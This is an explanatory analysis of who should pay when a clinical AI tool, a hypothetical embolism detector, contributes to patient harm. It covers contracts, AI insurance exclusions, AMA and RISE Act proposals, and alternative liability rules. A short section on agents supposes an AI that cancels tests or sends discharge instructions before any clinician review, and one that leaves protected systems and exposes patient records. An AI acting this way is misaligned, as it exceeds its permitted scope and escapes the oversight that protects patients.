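If a clinician reasonably relies on wrong advice from a tool, the trust can argue that nobody was negligent. The patient would then have to consider a claim against the developer, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may not treat stand-alone software as a product. According to Clyde & Co, the Act might cover a scanner with built-in AI but probably not a chatbot. An English patient harmed by stand-alone software could therefore have no strict liability claim where an EU patient would have one.

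## Dividing liability in advance through contracts, insurance and law reform

Courts and legislatures may take years to settle these questions. A hospital can settle some of them sooner by agreeing with the developer on who will bear the cost of a claim and by asking its insurers what they will cover.

A contract binds only the parties who sign it. The 54-year-old woman has no contract with the developer, so no agreement between the developer and the hospital reduces what she can claim from either. Their contract determines who bears the cost once one of them has paid her, and it can also determine whether anyone can prove what happened.

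### Contract terms

| Term | What it shifts | What it leaves with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's indemnity | The cost of covered claims, from the hospital to the developer | Having to prove a claim first |
| Liability cap | Costs above the cap, back to the hospital | The risk that neither can pay in full |
| Clause leaving all decisions to the clinician | Blame for wrong advice, towards the hospital | Persuading a court that the developer had duties of its own |
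| Notice of updates | The job of testing a new version, to the hospital | Harm from a version that nobody tested |
| Access to logs | Evidence, from the developer to the hospital | Obtaining that evidence, often by suing |
| Duty to report faults | Knowledge of faults found elsewhere, to the hospital | Harm that happened before the warning |

Suppose the hypothetical hospital pays $100,000 a year for the embolism tool, and the woman's claim costs $400,000, including legal fees. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse the other party for such a claim, and its value depends on which claims it covers. If the developer promises to cover claims "caused by a defect", it may owe the hospital nothing, because the tool was performing as specified when it missed the clot.

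A measurable trigger is safer for the hospital. The developer could agree to cover claims from any three-month period in which the tool's sensitivity falls below 85%. The hospital sees about 250 emboli in three months, so a tool with the usual 90% sensitivity would almost never fall below 85% by chance, while one that had dropped to 80% nearly always would. The tool was working normally when it missed the woman's embolus, so the hospital would still bear the cost of her claim, but it would have known when it signed that it was responsible for such misses.

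Some contracts instead require the hospital or clinician to indemnify the developer. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026) warns developers that clinicians lose trust in a company when its terms put all the risk of the model's mistakes on their own licences. It recommends clear performance claims, a defined intended use and "real indemnification". A hospital that cannot get an indemnity should at least refuse to give one for errors in software it cannot inspect.

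A cap can make an indemnity nearly worthless. If the developer's liability is capped at one year's fees of $100,000, the developer reimburses only that much of the woman's $400,000. If the cap applies to all claims in a year combined, and all 20 patients whose clots go undiagnosed because of the tool claim $400,000 each, the developer covers $100,000 of $8 million. The hospital can ask for a separate, higher cap on claims for injury to patients, and for proof of insurance, since a small company may not have millions of dollars of its own.

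Clauses that leave all decisions to the clinician are harder to negotiate away, and HeartWise's licence shows why developers want them. Such a clause can mean that a radiologist makes the diagnosis, which a hospital can reasonably accept. But it can also mean that the developer has no responsibility for the accuracy of the output. A hospital should not agree to that, because it is paying for the tested accuracy.

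The other terms in the table concern information, and they may matter more than the indemnity. The hospital needs about seven weeks to validate a new version, so it should ask for at least two months' notice of an update instead of 30 days, and for the right to keep the old version in the meantime. It should also store its own copy of the logs for as long as a patient can sue, which in many US states is two or three years and longer for children. Otherwise the evidence could disappear when the contract ends or the developer goes out of business.

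The developer's duty to report faults should cover faults that other customers find, with a deadline for passing them on. The contract should also leave the hospital free to tell patients, regulators and other hospitals about a fault. A confidentiality clause that prevented this would protect the developer's reputation but put patients elsewhere at risk.

### Insurance and AI exclusions

Several insurance policies could apply to the woman's injury. The hospital's and radiologist's malpractice policies cover harm from professional care and are the most likely to pay. The developer may have technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers failures of its product. However, this insurance is designed mainly for customers' financial losses and often excludes bodily injury. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, but often not when it results from professional services. A developer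 with both policies may therefore have no cover for a missed clot.

Insurers are now adding exclusions for AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), the exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies, and most policyholders had not checked their cover.

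In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally said that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. Kenneally's company plans to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits if they see that risk as large and poorly measured. Malpractice insurance is a separate product, and a hospital has to read its own policy to find out whether it contains similar exclusions.

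An exclusion's effect depends on its wording. One that applies only to generative AI would remove cover for a guideline assistant built on a language model but not for the embolism tool. One that applies to any injury "arising out of" the use of AI could remove cover for both. It might also remove cover for the radiologist's own mistake, because an insurer could argue that the grey indicator contributed to it. The chance that the tool caused a given miss on an unflagged scan is 40%, so the hospital and its insurer could argue for years about whether the exclusion applied.

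John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has similarly said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh has an interest in narrower exclusions because it earns money by selling cover, but the embolism example supports Doyle's argument.

The contract also needs to be consistent with the insurance policies. Liability policies commonly exclude obligations that the policyholder took on only by contract, so if the hospital promises to indemnify the developer, its insurer may refuse to cover the indemnity. If the hospital gives up its right to recover costs from the developer, it may also give up its insurer's right to do so, which could breach the policy. The hospital should show the draft contract to its insurer before signing and get written answers on whether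 the policy covers harm from wrong AI advice, missing alerts and staff use of unapproved chatbots.

Digital health executives' worries are a poor guide to what insurance to buy. A survey by the insurer Beazley found a gap between the risks they worry about and the ones that lead to claims, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it*.

### The dispute over agents

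Contracts for decision support assume that a clinician reviews the output, but an AI agent carries out tasks itself and may act before anyone has reviewed its output. If a hospital's agent read a patient's negative report, cancelled a follow-up test and sent discharge instructions before a clinician had checked any of it, a clause leaving all decisions to the clinician would describe a review that had not taken place.

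Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), said there was "a standoff" between many health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who would control agents and be responsible for them. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that health systems are deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks. In most US states, Anderson said, the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool.

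Hospitals also fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' records. That would be a privacy breach, which a cyber policy might cover instead of a malpractice policy. Ordinary security may not prevent it. According to Hinton, standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents.

Anderson saw signs of change in Utah, which was considering shared liability. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has obtained malpractice insurance. This shows that an insurer will cover a narrow task with a limited range of errors, but it is much weaker evidence that one would cover an agent that can act anywhere in a patient's record.

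The AMA published separate guidance on agents in October. According to Bruce's *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (2026), the AMA holds that AI should gain clinical authority only as evidence supports it. An older AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, went further on liability, saying that developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept this liability" for system failures and misdiagnoses. Until laboratories agree to accept similar liability, a hospital can limit agents to tasks where a person can reverse a mistake before it reaches the patient.

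### The AMA's case for protecting physicians

In 2023, the AMA adopted the principle that physicians' liability for using AI should be limited. In comments on the White House's AI action plan, it linked unclear liability to hesitation about adopting the technology.

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a more detailed framework (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*), which assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians should not be expected to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also objects to some vendors' contracts, and the framework targets indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays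 out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

In November, the AMA called for legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes the main demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended.
- Developers should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
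- Hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors should be responsible for harmful errors when they require the use of a particular product.

The case for protecting physicians from liability is strongest when they have no way to see the error. In one of the AMA's examples, a plausible treatment recommendation is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Suing a physician who could not have checked those inputs does nothing to correct them, but suing whoever supplied them might. The mock-jury experiments strengthen the case because they suggest that jurors may punish a physician for disagreeing with AI even when the disagreement was reasonable.

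The main argument against a liability shield for physicians is that negligence law already protects those who took reasonable care. A shield would still benefit careful physicians by sparing them the cost and worry of a lawsuit, but if courts decide cases correctly, it would change the verdict only for careless ones.

The shield's reach would also depend on what "as intended" means. Under the invented hospital's statement of intended use, a radiologist who shortened her search because the indicator was grey would be misusing the tool, so the shield would not cover the most common effect of automation bias. If "as intended" meant only that she opened the scan in the normal viewer, the shield would protect her even if she barely looked at it. A narrower law could protect physicians only from errors they could not have detected with the information available to them, which would cover the hidden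 laboratory result but not a clot visible on the scan.

The rule about required tools is easier to defend. The hospital chose the embolism tool, put its output on every workstation and set the time available for each scan, so it can prevent more errors than any one radiologist. But the hospital could avoid the rule by calling the tool optional while still expecting everyone to use it. The rule might also discourage it from requiring a tool that adds 80 diagnoses a year.

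Compulsory insurance would help patients injured by a developer that cannot pay. However, the new exclusions would be an obstacle, because requiring cover is of little use if insurers will not sell it. Doctronic's policy suggests that insurers could provide at least some of this cover.

Other medical bodies have taken a harder line with doctors. According to Law360, Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA complained that the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, had issued principles making the physician solely liable. The AMA favours shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, was surprised by the federation's emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly. However, one speaker on an AMA panel told physicians that they were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes",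 according to Medical Economics, but also wanted developers to be required to disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring AI systems, because flaws in "black box" systems are hard to identify. That is a fair reason to have developers investigate why a model fails, but a weaker reason to rely on them to detect the failure. The developer cannot calculate the embolism tool's sensitivity at the hospital without the patients' final diagnoses, which the hospital holds.

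Device makers resist additional monitoring too. AdvaMed, their trade association, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI devices and avoid burdensome monitoring requirements that apply regardless of a product's risk. A tool for summarising guidelines does need less monitoring than one that detects emboli. But if hospitals and developers each leave the monitoring to the other, a fall in the embolism tool's sensitivity could go unnoticed for years.

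### Conditional immunity for developers

The RISE Act would protect developers instead of doctors. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it in June 2025, and it went to committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill would give a developer immunity from civil claims over its AI's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the AI to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model's training, performance, limitations and instructions, and keep them up to date. Immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct. Professionals would remain subject to the usual standard of care.

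The best argument for this exchange is that lawsuits now give developers little reason to disclose weaknesses. If patients can rarely prove that the embolism tool caused a miss, the threat of a lawsuit does not improve the tool much. Conditional immunity could get hospitals the information they need about small outer branches before anybody is hurt. Lummis also argues that professionals can judge the tools they use if developers are open about them.

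But a patient can still die because of a weakness the developer has disclosed. After publishing the tool's 70% sensitivity in small branches, the developer would have less legal reason to improve it. The developer would also be immune from liability for ordinary carelessness in choosing training data or setting a threshold, even though doctors cannot correct those mistakes. Experiments on automation bias also weaken the bill's basic assumption, because well-informed clinicians still follow wrong advice.

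If Congress passed both the RISE Act and the AMA's proposal without reconciling them, the developer could be immune because it had published its documents, and the radiologist because she had used the tool as intended. The woman could then recover only from the hospital, and she would need to show that it had required the tool or had been careless itself.

### Strict and enterprise liability

Existing product liability requires a defect, but a stricter rule could make the developer pay whenever its tool and the clinicians both miss a clot. Patients would not have to prove carelessness, and the developer, which knows most about the model, would have a strong reason to improve it.

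But such a rule makes the developer pay for the tool's failures without rewarding it for the misses the tool prevents. Suppose every missed embolism costs $400,000. At the invented hospital, the developer would pay for 50 misses a year, including 30 that clinicians would have made anyway. That comes to $20 million, or $2,000 for each of the 10,000 scans. The tool also prevents 80 misses a year overall, but the developer receives only its fee for them. It would have to raise that fee enough to cover the liability or stop selling the tool, in which case 80 more embolisms a year would go undiagnosed.

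Enterprise liability makes one organisation responsible for all the harm from its activities, here the hospital. An American Law Institute study proposed something similar for US hospitals in 1991, long before current AI. If the invented hospital had to pay for every missed embolism, it would count the tool's benefits as well as its failures:

| Invented hospital, one year | Missed emboli | Cost at $400,000 each |
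|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 150 | $60 million |
| With the tool | 70 | $28 million |
| Saving | 80 | $32 million |

The hospital would want to use the tool and to catch the misses that remain. Rereading the amber scans takes 54 hours a year, and those scans include about 20 missed emboli. If the second radiologist found half of them in time to treat the patients, the hospital would avoid $4 million in claims. Under negligence law it would save much less, because most of those patients could never prove a case.

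Hospitals would object that they would be paying for missed clots that no reasonable radiologist could find, and small hospitals could not absorb the cost of a bad year. The rule would also be hard to confine to AI. If it covered only scans that software had processed, a hospital could avoid it by switching the software off, even though that would more than double the number of missed clots.

### Safe harbours and no-fault compensation

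A safe harbour would protect a hospital, clinician or developer from liability if it had followed specified safeguards. For the embolism tool, a legislature might require local validation, a locked version, monthly monitoring, stored outputs and prompt incident reporting. A hospital would then know what it had to do and have a financial reason to do it. At present, careful testing can produce evidence that a patient's lawyer later uses against the hospital.

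Safe harbours have two main weaknesses. Hospitals may do only what the list requires, even after better methods appear. More seriously, a hospital that had followed every item could still injure the woman, and she would then bear the loss herself. A legislature could reduce this second problem by protecting compliant hospitals from punitive damages but not from ordinary compensation, or by presuming that they were careful unless the patient proves otherwise.

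A no-fault compensation fund pays patients for eligible injuries without first determining who was careless. New Zealand's accident scheme does this for many treatment injuries, and the US does it for certain vaccine injuries, using a tax on each dose. A similar levy on AI-processed scans could fund a payment to the woman within months. Staff would have less reason to fear giving an honest account of what happened, because her payment would not depend on blaming them.

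Deciding which injuries qualify is difficult. If the fund paid only for harm that AI had caused, the woman would face the same 40% problem with the fund as in court. If it paid for every clot missed on an AI-processed scan, a patient whose radiologist had worked without AI would get nothing for an identical injury. A flat levy would also weaken hospitals' incentive to prevent harm, since a careless hospital would pay the same per scan as a careful one. A levy that rose with each hospital's claims would restore that incentive but penalise hospitals for discovering their mistakes.

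### Why the best rule depends on the record

The economic model in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) helps explain why none of these rules is best everywhere. It starts from what courts, insurers and regulators can use as evidence: inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions, follow-up instructions and outcomes. The model concerns AI that acts as a doctor, but much of its reasoning also applies to AI that advises one.

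A patient treated by an AI may get worse because the AI made an error, because she did not follow its advice, or because the disease progressed anyway. If the record distinguishes these causes, the law can make the AI's operator pay in full for the harm caused by the AI's errors and for nothing else. This gives the operator the right incentive to prevent those errors.

Dividing liability in advance may be impossible if the record isn't detailed enough to separate the AI's errors from the patient's conduct. Suppose an AI prescribes a blood thinner and the patient has another clot. If nobody can tell whether she took the drug, a rule that makes the AI's operator pay for the clot also insures her against the consequences of not taking it. A larger payment gives the operator a stronger reason to prevent prescribing errors, but it gives the patient a weaker reason to take the drug.

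In decision support, how carefully the radiologist searches a scan is also partly hidden. A rule that made the developer pay for every missed clot would give the developer a reason to prevent misses, but it would also protect a radiologist who had stopped looking at grey scans from liability. A log of how long she spent on the scan, or a reading she recorded before seeing the tool's output, would make her effort easier to judge and allow a more precise rule.

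For harm with several causes, Chan also argues that the law should score marginal responsibility, roughly how much the AI's conduct added to the harm, rather than label each case with its most likely cause. The invented hospital's 50 misses on unflagged scans show how a simple version would work. In each case, clinicians would most likely have missed the clot anyway, so the developer would pay nothing under a rule based on the most likely cause. With a score of 40%, it would pay $160,000 a case, or $8 million in total, which equals the cost of the 20 misses that the tool caused. The total is right even though nobody knows which 20 patients they were. However, each patient would receive less than her full loss, and 30 would receive money for harm the tool did not cause.

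The best rule in Chan's model depends on the record, and can be no liability, strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour, shared fault or a warranty with continuously varying payments. In the model, enterprise liability and no-fault compensation are ways to change who is liable or how compensation is financed.

Developers help to design the record, though, so a developer that expects lawsuits can shape both its tool's recommendations and the evidence on which a court will later rely. Chan calls this "algorithmic defensive design". The embolism tool's developer could store only "grey" and delete the score of 0.44, which is the woman's best evidence that a safer display would have marked her scan amber. It could add a warning about small branches to every scan, which radiologists would soon ignore but which would look good in court. Or it could make radiologists click a box confirming an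 independent review before they sign.

These features can look like safeguards, so a hospital should ask whether each one helps the radiologist find clots or only helps the developer win a liability dispute. The hospital can also specify in the contract which scores and times the tool must store. A legislature could go further and require courts to presume against whichever party controlled a missing record. The EU's new product liability rules already do something similar when a developer fails to disclose evidence despite a court order.

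### One missed embolism under each rule

The woman's case gives different results under each rule:

| Rule | Who pays for her missed clot | Who has most reason to prevent the next one | Who gains by not reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present US negligence law | The radiologist or hospital if careless; otherwise probably nobody | The radiologist and hospital | Radiologist, hospital and developer |
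| AMA proposals | The hospital if it required the tool, or the developer, if she can prove that the tool mattered | The hospital and developer | Hospital and developer |
| RISE Act | As now, but not a developer that met the conditions | The radiologist and hospital | Radiologist and hospital |
| Strict developer liability | The developer | The developer | Developer |
| Enterprise liability | The hospital | The hospital | Hospital |
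| Safe harbour | Nobody, if the hospital met every condition and has full protection | The hospital, up to the required standard | Nobody, if reporting is a condition and somebody checks |
| No-fault fund with a flat levy | Everyone who pays the levy | Nobody in particular | Nobody, financially |

Strict developer liability has an unexpected advantage in the last column, because the hospital would gain by reporting the miss and moving the cost to the developer. The hospital might even blame the tool too readily. Enterprise liability has the best incentives for prevention but the worst for disclosure, since the hospital that pays for a missed clot is also the organisation most likely to discover it.

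A legislature could reduce that conflict by requiring hospitals to search for missed clots. If the hypothetical hospital had to send an outside body a monthly list of patients diagnosed with an embolism soon after a negative report, it could not save money by failing to look. The list would still miss some patients, and any rule that makes the hospital pay would let it save money on each of them.
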